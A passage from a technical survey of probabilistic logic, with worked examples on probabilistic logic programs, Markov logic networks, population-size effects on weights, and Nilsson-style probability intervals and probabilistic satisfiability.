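A probability can carry over to new cases if no hidden common cause affects the attribute and the data include an object with a matching set of parents. Knowing the aggregate also helps. If we know that the attribute depends only on whether any signal shows "walk", data on cars with one signal are enough to make predictions about cars with two. The choice of aggregate in a probabilistic relational model can therefore determine whether the model applies to new cases.

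Ejaz and Bareinboim also cover interventions, such as a police officer sending a pedestrian across the road whatever the signal shows. They trained neural networks on simulated traffic scenes without supplying the aggregates. Networks trained on one scene often predicted the effects of interventions in another as accurately as networks trained on it. The networks did badly for a car with two signals when every car in the training scene had at most one, and adding a second training scene fixed this.

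### Independent facts and total choices

In a probabilistic logic program, all the uncertainty lies in a list of independent facts, and ordinary logical rules derive everything else. Taisuke Sato set out this approach, known as the distribution semantics, in 1995. David Poole's independent choice logic (1997) and the language ProbLog (2007) write the uncertain facts differently. However, the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Logic Programming Languages* translates such languages into one another, showing that they can express the same distributions.

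The following program has two uncertain facts and two rules:

- rain, with probability 0.4
- sprinkler, with probability 0.8
- wet if rain
- wet if sprinkler

A total choice sets each uncertain fact to true or false, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of these settings. The rules then derive whatever follows from the true facts. Any atomic sentence they cannot derive is false, so each total choice determines a single world.

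| Total choice | Probability | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and sprinkler | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | true |
| Rain only | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | true |
| Sprinkler only | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | true |
| Neither | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | false |

The probability of wet ground is 0.32 + 0.08 + 0.48 = 0.88. A shortcut is to multiply the probabilities that each cause is absent and subtract the product from 1, which gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.88. This works because the two causes are independent and either is enough to wet the ground.

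The program gives probability 0 to four of the eight worlds over rain, sprinkler and wet, those where the ground is dry despite rain or the sprinkler, or wet without either. A burst pipe would be impossible unless someone added a fact for it.

Unlike Bayesian networks, probabilistic logic programs can contain cycles. Suppose Alice and Bob each start smoking on their own with probability 0.3, and each one's smoking leads the other to smoke with probability 0.2. Alice smokes if she started on her own, or if Bob started on his own and influenced her, so the probability that she smokes is 1 − 0.7 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.342. If neither started on their own, neither smokes, because the rules derive nothing from circular support alone.

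Buchman and Poole (2016) warn in *Negation Without Negation in Probabilistic Logic Programming* that the numbers in a cyclic program are easy to misread. If Bob does not smoke, the probability that Alice smokes is 0.168/0.658, or about 0.26, rather than the baseline of 0.3 one might expect, because Bob's not smoking is evidence that Alice didn't influence him. Cycles that contain "not" cause more trouble because a total choice may then have no world or several, as a later section explains.

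### Dependent conclusions from independent facts

The independence assumption applies to the facts and not to the conclusions. If we add the rule "slippery if rain" to the program, the ground is slippery with probability 0.4 and wet with probability 0.88. If these conclusions were independent, the ground would be both slippery and wet with probability 0.352. The correct probability is 0.4, because rain causes both.

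Two derivations of the same conclusion can share a fact. *Probabilistic Logic Programming Languages* gives an example about Stromboli, a volcanic island where two geological faults meet. A sudden release of energy has probability 0.7, and if it happens, each fault independently leads to an eruption with probability 0.6. The probability of an eruption is 0.7 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.588. Each fault alone causes an eruption with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Combining these two figures as if they were independent would count the energy release twice and give 1 − 0.58 × 0.58 = 0.664.

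Independent facts can also produce any dependence we like, provided we add enough of them. The ten observations about rain and wet ground need three:

- rain, with probability 0.4
- soaking, with probability 0.75
- other water, with probability 1/3
- wet if rain and soaking
- wet if not rain and other water

Rain and wet ground occur together with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, and wet ground without rain has probability 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, as in the table. The same method encodes any Bayesian network with yes-or-no variables, using one fact for each row of each probability table. A fully connected network can represent any joint distribution over its variables, so a program with independent facts can too.

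Independent facts therefore do not restrict which distributions a program can represent. Listing rain and sprinkler as separate facts assumes that they are independent, but a modeller can avoid this assumption by adding facts that link them. A program for an arbitrary distribution over five weather variables needs 31 facts, as many as the free parameters in the full table, so it is no more compact than the table.

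### What programs without negation cannot express

The encoding above uses the condition "not rain", but this particular table doesn't need it. If other water wets the ground with probability 1/3 whatever the weather, and rain wets it through a separate fact with probability 0.625, then the probability of wet ground when it rains is 1 − 2/3 × 0.375 = 0.75.

This works only because rain makes wet ground more likely. In the previous section's garden example, the sprinkler runs with probability 1/3 on dry days and 1/4 on rainy ones. Buchman and Poole point out that acyclic rules without negation cannot express this decrease. A rule with the condition "rain" can only add ways for the sprinkler to run on rainy days, and a rule without it applies in all weather, so rain can never make the sprinkler less likely to run.

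Cycles do not remove the limit. For programs with two variables a and b and no negation, Buchman and Poole prove that

P(a and b) ≥ P(a | not b) × P(b | not a).

In the second distribution from the first section, rain and wet have the same probabilities as in the ten observations but never occur together. The left side is then 0 and the right side is 0.8 × 0.83, or about 0.67, so no such program can represent this distribution.

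Their remedy is to keep the rules free of negation and allow negative probabilities for some facts. In the example, the sprinkler runs with probability 1/3 in all weather, and an added rule makes it run with "probability" −1/8 when it rains. The probability that it runs on a rainy day is then 1 − 2/3 × 9/8 = 1/4, as required. A probability of −1/8 has no meaning by itself, but it is attached only to an auxiliary fact, and the probabilities of rain and sprinkler are all between 0 and 1.

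Taking logarithms makes this more intuitive. Buchman and Poole define the strength of a rule with probability p as −ln(1 − p), so that the strengths of separate causes add. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 have strengths of 0.51 and 1.61, and their sum of 2.12 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. A negative probability has a negative strength, which reduces the total. Negative strengths can express any table in which the conclusion is never certain. They allow exact methods that cannot handle negation to run on more programs, but they may make approximate methods unreliable.

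### Inference by weighted model counting

Listing every total choice soon becomes impractical, so most systems first collect the derivations of the query into a logical formula over the facts. For wet ground in the two-rule program, the formula is "rain or sprinkler". For the eruption, it is "release and (first fault or second fault)", where "first fault" and "second fault" stand for the facts that decide whether each fault leads to an eruption.

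Weighted model counting then computes the probability of the formula. Each fact with probability p has weight p when true and 1 − p when false, the weight of a total choice is the product of these weights, and the answer is the total weight of the choices that make the formula true:

P(query) = sum over total choices that satisfy the formula of the product of their weights.

Many systems rewrite the formula so that they can compute this sum without listing the choices. In the rewritten formula, alternatives joined by "or" must exclude each other, so that their probabilities can be added, and parts joined by "and" must share no facts, so that their probabilities can be multiplied. "Rain or sprinkler" becomes "rain, or no rain and sprinkler", which gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88. The energy release appears only once in the eruption formula, which avoids the double counting. The calculation then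 takes time proportional to the length of the rewritten formula, which can be exponentially longer than the original.

The problem is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. As with Bayesian networks, giving every fact probability 0.5 turns the calculation into such a count. Leslie Valiant's 1979 work on counting problems implies that the problem is hard even for programs without cycles or negation where every rule has the form "goal if a and b". The problem is hard because the derivations share facts.

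### Easy and hard queries in databases

The simplest case is a tuple-independent database, in which each row of a table is present with a stated probability, independently of all other rows. The rows correspond to uncertain facts, and a query corresponds to the rules. Databases may hold millions of rows while queries are short, so it is useful to know how computing time grows with the data for a fixed query.

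A database might have three tables that list which students are diligent, who takes which course, and which courses are hard. The probability of the query "does some diligent student take some course?" is easy to compute, because we can handle each student separately. If Alice is diligent with probability 0.5 and takes each of two courses with probability 0.5, she satisfies the query with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.375. If the same numbers hold for Bob, the answer is 1 − 0.625 × 0.625, or about 0.61. The computation time grows only in proportion to the number of rows.

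The query "does some diligent student take some hard course?" is #P-hard. We cannot handle the students separately, because two of them may take the same course, and its difficulty then affects both. We cannot handle the courses separately either, because one student may take several.

Nilesh Dalvi and Dan Suciu showed in 2004 how to tell such queries apart when each table appears only once in the query. The query is easy if, for every two unknowns, the lists of tables that mention them have nothing in common or one contains the other. In the first query, the course appears only in the enrolment table, which also mentions the student, so the student's list contains the course's. In the second, the student appears in "diligent" and "takes" and the course in "takes" and "hard", so the lists overlap but neither contains the other. In 2012 Dalvi and Suciu extended the result to all queries built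 from "and", "or" and "there is", showing that each one either takes polynomial time in the size of the database or is #P-hard.

Hardness here means that the query is slow on some databases. If few students share courses, the graph of enrolments is nearly a tree, and the methods for low treewidth still work.

An easy query can become hard if the rows are not independent. Suppose the school may cancel courses, and a cancelled course loses all its students at once, so the enrolments are no longer independent. We can restore independence by adding a table of the courses that run, but the first query then becomes "does some diligent student take some course that runs?", which has the same form as the hard query.

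## Weighted formulas in Markov logic networks

Bayesian networks and probabilistic logic programs compute the probability of each world from probabilities supplied for its parts. A Markov logic network instead scores each world based on the formulas that are true in it, then divides each score by the total so that the results sum to 1. The formulas can use all of first-order logic, and they may form cycles or contradict one another.

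### From weights to probabilities

Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov Logic Networks*, define a network as a list of formulas, each with a real number as its weight. Grounding applies each formula to every combination of named objects. The probability of a world is then

P(world) = (1/Z) × exp(sum over formulas of weight × number of true groundings),

where exp(x) means e^x and Z, the normalising sum, is the total of these exponentials over all worlds. Each true grounding of a formula with weight w multiplies the world's score by e^w. If w is positive, worlds that violate the formula are less probable but still possible.

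Take the single formula "if rain then wet". It is true in three of the four worlds, which each score e^w, and false in "rain only", which scores 1. Therefore Z = 3e^w + 1, and

P(rain only) = 1/(3e^w + 1) and P(wet | rain) = e^w/(e^w + 1).

The formula is true in nine of the ten observations from the first section. The maximum-likelihood weight makes the formula's probability in the network equal to this frequency, 0.9, so e^w = 3 and w = 1.10. "Rain only" then has probability 0.1 and the other three worlds 0.3 each. This gives the right values for P(rain), 0.4, and P(wet | rain), 0.75. But wet ground gets probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, because a network with only this formula gives equal probability to the three worlds that satisfy it.

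Adding two formulas fixes this. With weights of 0.41 for "rain", −0.69 for "wet" and 1.79 for "if rain then wet", the four scores are 6, 3, 1.5 and 4.5, in the order of the original table. Dividing them by their sum, 15, reproduces the table exactly. Richardson and Domingos prove that a network can represent any distribution over a finite set of yes-or-no variables, using one formula per world if necessary. As with programs, the restrictions come from using only a few formulas.

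### Which sentences are independent

The independences can be read from a graph with an undirected edge between any two atomic sentences that appear together in a ground formula. Each atomic sentence is independent of all the others given its neighbours. For example, if the formulas are "smoking causes cancer" and "friends either both smoke or both don't", then "Alice has cancer" has only one neighbour, "Alice smokes". Once we know whether Alice smokes, learning whether Bob smokes gives no further information about whether she has cancer.

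The formulas need not be independent. For example, when "if rain then wet" and "if wet then slippery" each have a weight of 1.10, each is true with probability 0.875. If they were independent, both would be true with probability 0.77. The actual probability is 0.75 because no world violates both formulas, since the first is false only when the ground is dry and the second only when it is wet.

Undirected edges cannot represent the independence in a collider. In the garden with a sprinkler on a timer, rain and the sprinkler are independent until we observe whether the grass is wet. A ground formula that mentions rain, sprinkler and wet puts an edge between each pair, so this independence depends on the weights and cannot be read from the graph.

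The edges in a Markov logic network can form cycles. A probabilistic relational model cannot let classmates influence each other's diligence, but a Markov logic network can include the formula "classmates are either both diligent or both not". *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks* (Koponen, 2025) gives the example of flu, where each person's risk depends on how many others are ill. Koponen also proves that some Markov logic networks have distributions that no template based on a directed graph can match in large populations, and that some directed templates have distributions that no Markov logic network without "every" or "some" in its formulas can match.

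### Contradictory formulas

Suppose one source says "rain" and another says "not rain", and we give these formulas weights 2 and 1. A world with rain scores e² and a world without it scores e, so

P(rain) = e²/(e² + e) = 0.73.

Only the difference between the weights matters, so weights of 10 and 9 give the same answer.

The same happens with less obvious contradictions. No world satisfies all of "rain", "if rain then wet" and "not wet", so in classical logic every conclusion follows from them. If each formula has weight 1 in a Markov logic network, the three worlds that violate only one formula have probability 0.30 each, and the world with wet ground but no rain, which violates two, has probability 0.11. Rain then has probability 0.59 and wet ground 0.41.

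Richardson and Domingos met this problem when they asked four volunteers to write rules about a university department, such as "each student has at most one adviser". The combined list of 96 formulas was inconsistent, so no world satisfied all of them. To include a purely logical method in their comparison, they had to use the worlds that satisfied the most ground clauses instead. A Markov logic network can use an inconsistent list directly. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025), which applies weighted rules to recognising inputs unlike a neural network's training data, cites this tolerance of inconsistency as an advantage over strict rules.

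The disadvantage is that a contradiction may not show in the answer. *Coherence and Compatibility of Markov Logic Networks* (Thimm, 2014) points out that a sentence and its negation, both with weight 10, give the sentence probability 0.5. A network with no formulas gives the same answer, so a user cannot tell strong conflicting evidence from no evidence.

### What a weight means

A formula's weight is the log odds between a world where it is true and a world where it is false, other things being equal. Often other things cannot be equal, because changing one formula's truth value can change another's. For example, "if rain then wet" is false only when "rain" is true, so if "rain" has its own weight, that weight also affects the comparison. In the two networks fitted to the ten observations, "if rain then wet" has weights of 1.10 and 1.79, although its probability is 0.9 in both.

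Richardson and Domingos therefore advise against choosing weights one at a time. They suggest assigning each formula a probability, treating these probabilities as frequencies in data, and learning all the weights together. This requires the probabilities to be coherent. Papai, Kautz and Stefankovic (2013), in *Reasoning Under the Principle of Maximum Entropy for Modal Logics*, note that the result is the maximum entropy distribution among those that match the stated probabilities. The next section explains this principle.

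Thimm measures how misleading it would be to read the weights separately. If a formula were the only one in the network, a probability of p would require the weight

g = ln(r × p/(1 − p)),

where r is the number of worlds that violate the formula divided by the number that satisfy it. For "if rain then wet", r is 1/3, so p = 0.9 gives ln 3, or 1.10, as before. Thimm reverses this calculation to get an intended probability from each weight and compares it with the probability in the whole network. In one version, the score is 1 minus the largest gap. Thimm calls the score "coherence", although a network with finite weights always has a joint distribution and is therefore coherent in the sense used so far.

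In the example with "rain" at weight 2 and "not rain" at weight 1, the intended probabilities are 0.88 and 0.73, but the actual ones are 0.73 and 0.27. The largest gap is 0.46, so the score is 0.54. A network containing a sentence and its negation, each with weight 10, scores 0.5, while the empty network scores 1, so the measure distinguishes conflict from ignorance.

Thimm also uses the score to check whether different experts' networks are compatible. One network contains the rules "Quakers are pacifists" and "Republicans are not pacifists", each with an intended probability of 0.95. In another, it is certain that Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Separately they score 0.98 and 1, but the merged network scores 0.55, because each rule now holds for Nixon with probability only 0.5.

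A network with a low score can still have the correct distribution. The three-formula network that reproduces the ten observations exactly scores 0.8, because a reader would infer a probability of 0.6 from the weight of "rain", but the actual probability is 0.4. The measure is most useful for weights that an expert chose by hand, and gives little information about weights learned together from data.

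### The normalising sum

Computing Z directly means adding up the scores of all worlds, of which there may be very many. The university database has 4,106,841 ground atomic sentences, of which only 3,380 are true. Computing Z exactly is #P-hard in general, as is exact inference in Bayesian networks. Weighted model counting applies here too. For each ground formula with weight w, we add an atomic sentence that is true exactly when the formula is, and give it weight e^w when true and 1 when false.

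Richardson and Domingos avoid computing Z by using Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks an atomic sentence and redraws its truth value given those of its neighbours. Z cancels because each step compares only two worlds that differ only in that sentence's truth value. The estimated probability of a sentence is the share of samples in which it is true.

Finding the best weights also takes a lot of computation, because it requires comparing the number of true groundings in the data with the number the network predicts, and computing that prediction is an inference problem. Richardson and Domingos instead choose weights that predict each atomic sentence well from its neighbours in the data. This avoids inference during learning, but Domingos and Lowd (2019) warn in *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic* that the results may be poor when a query depends on a long chain of inferences.

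Lifted inference saves work by treating interchangeable objects together. Suppose that there are n gardens and the formula is "if it rains, garden x is wet". If it doesn't rain, every grounding is true, so each garden contributes e^w whether it is wet or dry, or 2e^w in total. If it rains, a garden contributes e^w when wet and 1 when dry. Therefore

Z = (2e^w)^n + (e^w + 1)^n,

which has two terms instead of one for each of the 2^(n+1) worlds.

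This works because nothing we know distinguishes one garden from another. Detailed evidence, such as a list of who is friends with whom, can make every object different, so that symmetry no longer reduces the computation. *Tractable Weighted First-Order Model Counting with Bounded Treewidth Binary Evidence* (2025) deals with a case where efficient counting is still possible, when the evidence about pairs of objects forms a graph of low treewidth. *Domain-Liftability of Relational Marginal Polytopes* (2020) shows that symmetry does not help in general with a related problem, deciding whether any distribution gives a list of formulas the frequencies we want.

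### When the population grows

The formula for Z also shows what happens when we apply a weight learned from one garden to many. Dividing its two terms gives the odds against rain:

P(no rain)/P(rain) = (2e^w/(e^w + 1))^n.

With the learned weight, e^w = 3, each garden multiplies the odds against rain by 6/4 = 1.5. The probability of rain is 0.4 with one garden, 0.31 with two and 0.017 with ten, although nobody has observed anything about the additional gardens. It falls because each added garden is another place where a rainy world could violate the formula. Adding the formula "rain" with a positive weight could restore the probability to 0.4 for ten gardens, but the probability would then be wrong for eleven.

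Jaeger and Schulte (2018), in *Inference, Learning, and Population Size*, call a model projective if its distribution for a group of m objects is the same whether we model the group alone or as part of a larger population. For example, predictions about the 100 members of a Facebook group should not change just because 1,000 strangers join the site.

They prove that a Markov logic network is projective if all the atomic sentences in each formula contain the same variables. "If x smokes, x has cancer" meets this condition, but "If x and y are friends, x smokes exactly when y does" does not, because "x smokes" does not contain y. The condition is very restrictive. For example, it requires whether Alice smokes to be independent of whether Alice and Bob are friends.

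Choosing a new weight for each population size cannot always solve the problem. In an example adapted from Jaeger and Schulte, the only formula is "x is sociable and x knows y". Suppose the population is two and we learn that nobody knows anybody, themselves included. The formula is then false for every pair, so each person is sociable with probability 0.5 whatever the weight. Now add a third person and keep the same evidence about the first two. Each of them might still know the third person, and with e^w = 3 this raises their probability of being sociable to 4/6, or about 0.67, which no weight in the two-person network can reproduce.

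The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Domingos and Lowd note that weights can also be set so that the probabilities are normalised locally, as in a Bayesian network. For the gardens, we can write one formula for each combination of weather (rain or no rain) and garden state (wet or dry), and set its weight to the logarithm of the corresponding conditional probability, such as ln 0.75 for a wet garden when it rains. The scores for a garden's two states then sum to 1 in either weather. If "rain" and "not rain" have weights ln 0.4 and ln 0.6, the probability of rain stays at 0.4 for any number of gardens. However, these weights are the logarithms of the entries in a Bayesian network's tables, so we can no longer choose them freely, which was what made cycles easy to handle.

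### Rescaling the weights

Another approach reduces the weights as the population grows. *Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks* (Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2018) counts how many groundings of a formula can involve each of its atomic sentences and divides the formula's weight by the largest count. In the garden example, "rain" appears in all n groundings, so the weight becomes w/n.

| Gardens | P(rain), fixed weight | P(wet given rain), fixed weight | P(rain), weight divided by n | P(wet given rain), weight divided by n |
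|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 100 | less than 10^−17 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The correction keeps the probability of rain nearly stable, but rain has less and less effect on whether gardens are wet as n grows. Weitkämper (2021), in *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression*, analyses a formula of this form. Whether the positive weight is fixed or rescaled, the overall probability that a garden is wet approaches 0.5 as n grows, so the weight no longer affects it. Weitkämper recommends directed models, where the scaling can be specific to the sentence whose probability we are computing, and proves that the parameters then keep their influence.

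Mittal and colleagues tested their correction on simulated data about friends and smoking. They trained networks on populations of 20 to 100 people and tested them on up to 1,000. The task was to predict who smoked, given all the friendships and half of the smoking habits. All the methods did equally well on small populations. On large ones, accuracy fell sharply for ordinary networks and for an earlier method that learns how weights should vary with population size. It fell much less for the corrected networks.

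Domingos and Lowd argue that ordinary networks work well in practice despite such changes, because an object in a large population usually has only a few more relations than one in a small population. The simulation does not contradict this, because it makes people in different groups friends with probability 0.1 regardless of population size. The average person therefore has about 16 friends in a population of 100 and about 120 in a population of 1,000, whereas real friendships do not increase that way. The drift is therefore most serious when one sentence is linked to the whole population, as rain is to every garden, or when a network trained on a small sample of a dense relation is applied to all of it.

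Singla and Domingos (2007), in *Markov Logic in Infinite Domains*, find that even an infinite population has at least one suitable distribution if every atomic sentence has finitely many neighbours. The distribution is unique if the weights that connect sentences are small enough, but there may be several if the weights are larger.

### Weights in very large populations

Recent results suggest that a general correction is unlikely. Koponen shows that increasing the weight and increasing the population can have opposite effects. For example, the probability that the formula "x is not linked to both y and z" holds without exception approaches 1 as its weight grows in a fixed population, but approaches 0 as the population grows with the weight fixed. Koponen also finds that when the language has only one property and no relations, the weights keep their influence without rescaling, so whether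 a correction is needed depends on the formulas.

*Random coloured digraphs defined by a Markov logic network* (Tousinejad and Koponen, 2026) studies networks with one property, one relation and formulas about pairs. Suppose the property is smoking, and pairs with the same habit have a slightly higher total weight than mixed pairs. In a population of n people, all n² ordered pairs match if everyone has the same habit, and about half match if the population is evenly divided. Agreement therefore raises the logarithm of the score by an amount proportional to n², while the logarithm of the number of ways to divide the population grows only in proportion to n. However small the difference in weight, a large enough population almost certainly consists entirely of smokers or entirely of non-smokers, with probability 0.5 each.

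They show that a network can behave in three ways as its population grows. The probability of every first-order sentence may approach 0 or 1, as is common in random structures. Every probability may approach a limit, with some limits strictly between 0 and 1, as in the smoking example. The third possibility is that the probability of some sentence does not converge. An arbitrarily small change to the weights can switch a network between these behaviours, although for this family a short calculation from the weights determines which one applies. Dividing the weights by n removes the instability, but then the weights have no effect on the limiting probability of any first-order sentence.

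A weight estimated from a small population may thus be a poor guide to a large one, even if the estimate is very precise.

### Hard formulas

Hard formulas, which have infinite weight, express rules that should have no exceptions, such as "if x is a sibling of y, then y is a sibling of x". Under the usual definition, given in *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* (2026), any world that violates a hard formula has probability 0, and the soft formulas determine the probabilities of the remaining worlds as before.

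When "if rain then wet" is hard and is the only formula, "rain only" has probability 0 and the other three worlds have probability 1/3 each, so P(wet | rain) is exactly 1. More generally, Richardson and Domingos prove that if the formulas are consistent and their weights are all equal and increase without limit, the distribution becomes uniform over the worlds that satisfy every formula. A sentence then has probability 1 in the limit exactly when it follows logically from the formulas, so classical logic is a special case of Markov logic.

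Hard formulas also bring back the consistency assumption, since they must be consistent with one another even if the soft formulas contain contradictions. If "rain" is hard and "not rain" has weight 1, rain has probability 1. If both are hard, every world scores 0, so Z is 0 and there is no distribution.

If all weights are finite, every world has a score above 0, so any consistent evidence has positive probability. Evidence that violates a hard formula has probability 0, and conditioning on it gives 0/0. When some worlds have probability 0, theorems that link independences to the graph can also fail, and a Gibbs sampler can get stuck in one part of the distribution, as a later section on conditioning explains.

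## Probability intervals when no independence is assumed

The systems described so far compute a single probability for every query by using assumptions to fill in whatever the user left out. Nilsson's probabilistic logic adds no such assumptions. It considers every joint distribution consistent with the user's statements and returns the smallest and largest probabilities these distributions give the query, called its lower and upper probabilities.

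### One unknown for each world

Suppose we know only two facts about the ten observations, P(rain) = 0.4 and P(wet) = 0.5, and want P(rain and wet). The unknowns are the probabilities of the four worlds, written n for "neither", w for "wet only", r for "rain only" and b for "both". They must satisfy

n + w + r + b = 1, r + b = 0.4 and w + b = 0.5,

and none of them may be negative. The task is to find the smallest and largest possible b. This is a linear programme, meaning that we minimise or maximise a weighted sum of unknowns under linear equations and inequalities. Hansen, Jaumard and colleagues (1999), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability with Imprecise Probabilities*, credit this formulation to Theodore Hailperin, who published it in 1965, and trace the problem back to George Boole's *The Laws of Thought* of 1854.

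The three equations leave one unknown free. In terms of b, the other three are r = 0.4 − b, w = 0.5 − b and n = 0.1 + b. Neither b nor r can be negative, so b, which is P(rain and wet), lies in [0, 0.4]. It would be 0.2 if rain and wet were independent, and it is 0.3 in the ten observations. P(wet | rain) is b/0.4, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

The same elimination works for any two sentences and gives the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

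max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

The upper bound holds because A and B are each true in every world where "A and B" is true. The lower bound holds because two sentences whose probabilities add up to more than 1 must overlap. For "A or B", the bounds are max(P(A), P(B)) and min(1, P(A) + P(B)). The bounds are most useful for nearly certain sentences. If A has probability 0.9 and B has probability 0.8, the probability of "A and B" lies in [0.7, 0.8].

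The same programme can include other kinds of statement. An expert who is unsure about a probability can give a range, which becomes two inequalities, or can say only that wet ground is more likely than rain. The conditional statement P(wet | rain) = 0.75 becomes b − 0.75 × (r + b) = 0. Adding it to the two statements above gives b = 0.3, which determines the whole table of ten observations. If rain has probability 0, however, this translation makes any statement conditional on rain trivially true, a problem discussed in a later section.

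Nilsson points out that adding a statement can narrow the interval but never widen or move it, so an answer never has to be withdrawn when more information arrives. The interval's width also measures ignorance. A treatment known to work in half of all cases has a 0.5 probability of success, while an unstudied one has the interval [0, 1].

### How intervals widen along a chain

Let P(a) = 0.7 and P(if a then b) = 0.9. The rule is false only when a is true and b is false, so that world has probability 0.1. The rest of a's probability, 0.6, belongs to the world where both are true. The remaining 0.3 belongs to worlds without a, and nothing determines how it divides between b and not b. P(b) is therefore at least 0.6 and at most 0.9. In general,

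P(a) + P(if a then b) − 1 ≤ P(b) ≤ P(if a then b).

Suppose that further rules lead from b to c, from c to d and so on, each with probability 0.9. The lower bound falls by 0.1 with each rule because, in the worst case, each rule's exceptions fall in a different part of the worlds where a is true. The bounds are wide partly because "if a then b" is a weak statement. If an expert gives conditional probabilities instead, P(b | a) = 0.9 and so on, each step multiplies the lower bound by 0.9, so it falls more slowly.

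| Rules in the chain | "If … then" rules with probability 0.9 | Conditional probabilities of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.63 to 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.51 to 0.94 |
| 7 | 0 to 0.90 | 0.33 to 0.96 |

After seven "if … then" rules we know only that the last sentence has probability at most 0.9.

Rules about many objects can give even wider intervals. In an example adapted from Nilsson, "someone is diligent" has probability 0.7 and "everyone who is diligent passes" has probability 0.9. The probability of "someone passes" then lies in [0.6, 1]. The upper bound is now 1 because Bob can pass even if Alice breaks the rule by being diligent and not passing.

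Applying such bounds one step at a time is quick but can lose information. From P(rain) = 0.4 and P(wet) = 0.5, the Fréchet bounds give [0, 0.4] for "rain and wet" and [0.1, 0.5] for "wet without rain". Combining these with the bounds for "or" gives [0.1, 0.9] for "rain and wet, or wet without rain". But this sentence is true exactly when the ground is wet, so its probability is 0.5, which the full linear programme also gives. *Merging the Local and Global Approaches to Probabilistic Satisfiability* (2004) combines the two approaches, using intervals from the step-by-step rules to speed up the linear programme and the programme's solution to check whether those intervals were as narrow as possible.

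### Checking coherence is NP-complete

A linear programme has no solution if the statements are incoherent. Finger and De Bona, in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, give the example of three friends who visit a bar. At least two of them are there every night, yet each claims to go on only 60% of nights. The claims are incoherent, because they imply an average attendance of 1.8, which is less than 2. If two of the friends are right, the third must go on at least 80% of nights. A later section discusses what to do about incoherent statements.

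Deciding whether a solution exists is called probabilistic satisfiability. It is difficult because n atomic sentences give 2^n unknowns. Nilsson already considered the direct method impractical for about a dozen sentences.

Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. It is NP-hard because ordinary consistency is the special case where every sentence has probability 1. They also showed that it stays hard when every sentence is a clause with at most two parts, such as "not rain or wet". Ordinary consistency is easy to check for such clauses, so the probabilities add difficulty.

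The proof uses the NP-complete problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that connected points differ. For each point, the sentences "it is red", "it is green" and "it is blue" each get probability 1/3. Two-part clauses with probability 1 rule out two colours for one point and the same colour for connected points. Since the three colours exclude one another and their probabilities add up to 1, every point has a colour in every world of positive probability, without the three-part clause needed to state this directly. Each such world is therefore a valid colouring. Conversely, any valid colouring gives a suitable distribution, because cycling the colours produces two more valid colourings, and each of the three can be given probability 1/3.

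### Why a few worlds are enough

If m statements are coherent, some distribution that gives positive probability to at most m + 1 worlds satisfies them. We can therefore write down a solution that is short enough to check quickly, even though n atomic sentences give 2^n worlds. The m statements and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 make m + 1 equations. When more than m + 1 worlds have positive probability, we can shift probability among them without changing any of the totals until one world reaches 0. We repeat this until at most m + 1 worlds are left. For 100 statements about 50 atomic sentences, at most 101 of the roughly 10^15 worlds need positive probability.

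The distributions at the ends of an interval can include zero-probability worlds. P(rain and wet) is 0 when the four worlds, in the order of the original table, have probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0, and it is 0.4 when they have probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0.4. If every world had to have positive probability, P(rain and wet) could get arbitrarily close to 0 or 0.4 but never reach either.

Column generation uses this sparseness by working with a small set of worlds and adding others only when they help. The following steps find the largest P(rain and wet).

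1. Start with "neither", "wet only" and "rain only". Their probabilities must be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, so the query has probability 0.
2. Look for a missing world that would raise the query's probability. "Both" does. Probability moved there comes in equal amounts from "rain only" and "wet only", and "neither" gains the same amount, so P(rain) and P(wet) stay the same.
3. Move as much as possible. "Rain only" runs out when "both" reaches 0.4.
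4. Search again. The only missing world is now "rain only", and adding it back would lower the query's probability, so 0.4 is the maximum.

A large problem has too many missing worlds to inspect one by one, but solving the small programme also yields a weight for each statement. The best world to add is the one where the true sentences have the greatest total weight. Finding this world is NP-hard too, but fast heuristics usually find a world that improves the answer. An exact search is needed only to confirm that no such world remains.

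Georgakopoulos and colleagues proposed this approach, and in 1991 *Column Generation Methods for Probabilistic Logic* reported solving problems with up to 140 variables and 300 clauses. By 1999, Hansen and colleagues had reported problems with up to 500 sentences, and Klinov and Parsia later extended the technique to a probabilistic description logic, which goes beyond propositional sentences. These problems are far too large to solve by listing the worlds, but Finger and De Bona remark that people rarely, if ever, applied the early programs to practical problems. Finger and De Bona's version separates the certain sentences from those with probabilities between 0 and 1, and uses a fast consistency checker to find worlds that satisfy the certain ones. The number of worlds in a solution then depends only on the uncertain sentences.

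They also found that hard cases are concentrated in a narrow range. Most random problems with 40 variables and four uncertain sentences were coherent below about four clauses per variable and incoherent above it. Problems near that point took the longest.

Nilsson had suggested a cruder shortcut of rounding the given probabilities to 0 or 1 and keeping only worlds close to that pattern. Leaving out worlds can only narrow the interval, so the result may exclude the true probability. Column generation avoids this error by searching until no missing world would change the answer.

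### When the statements form a tree

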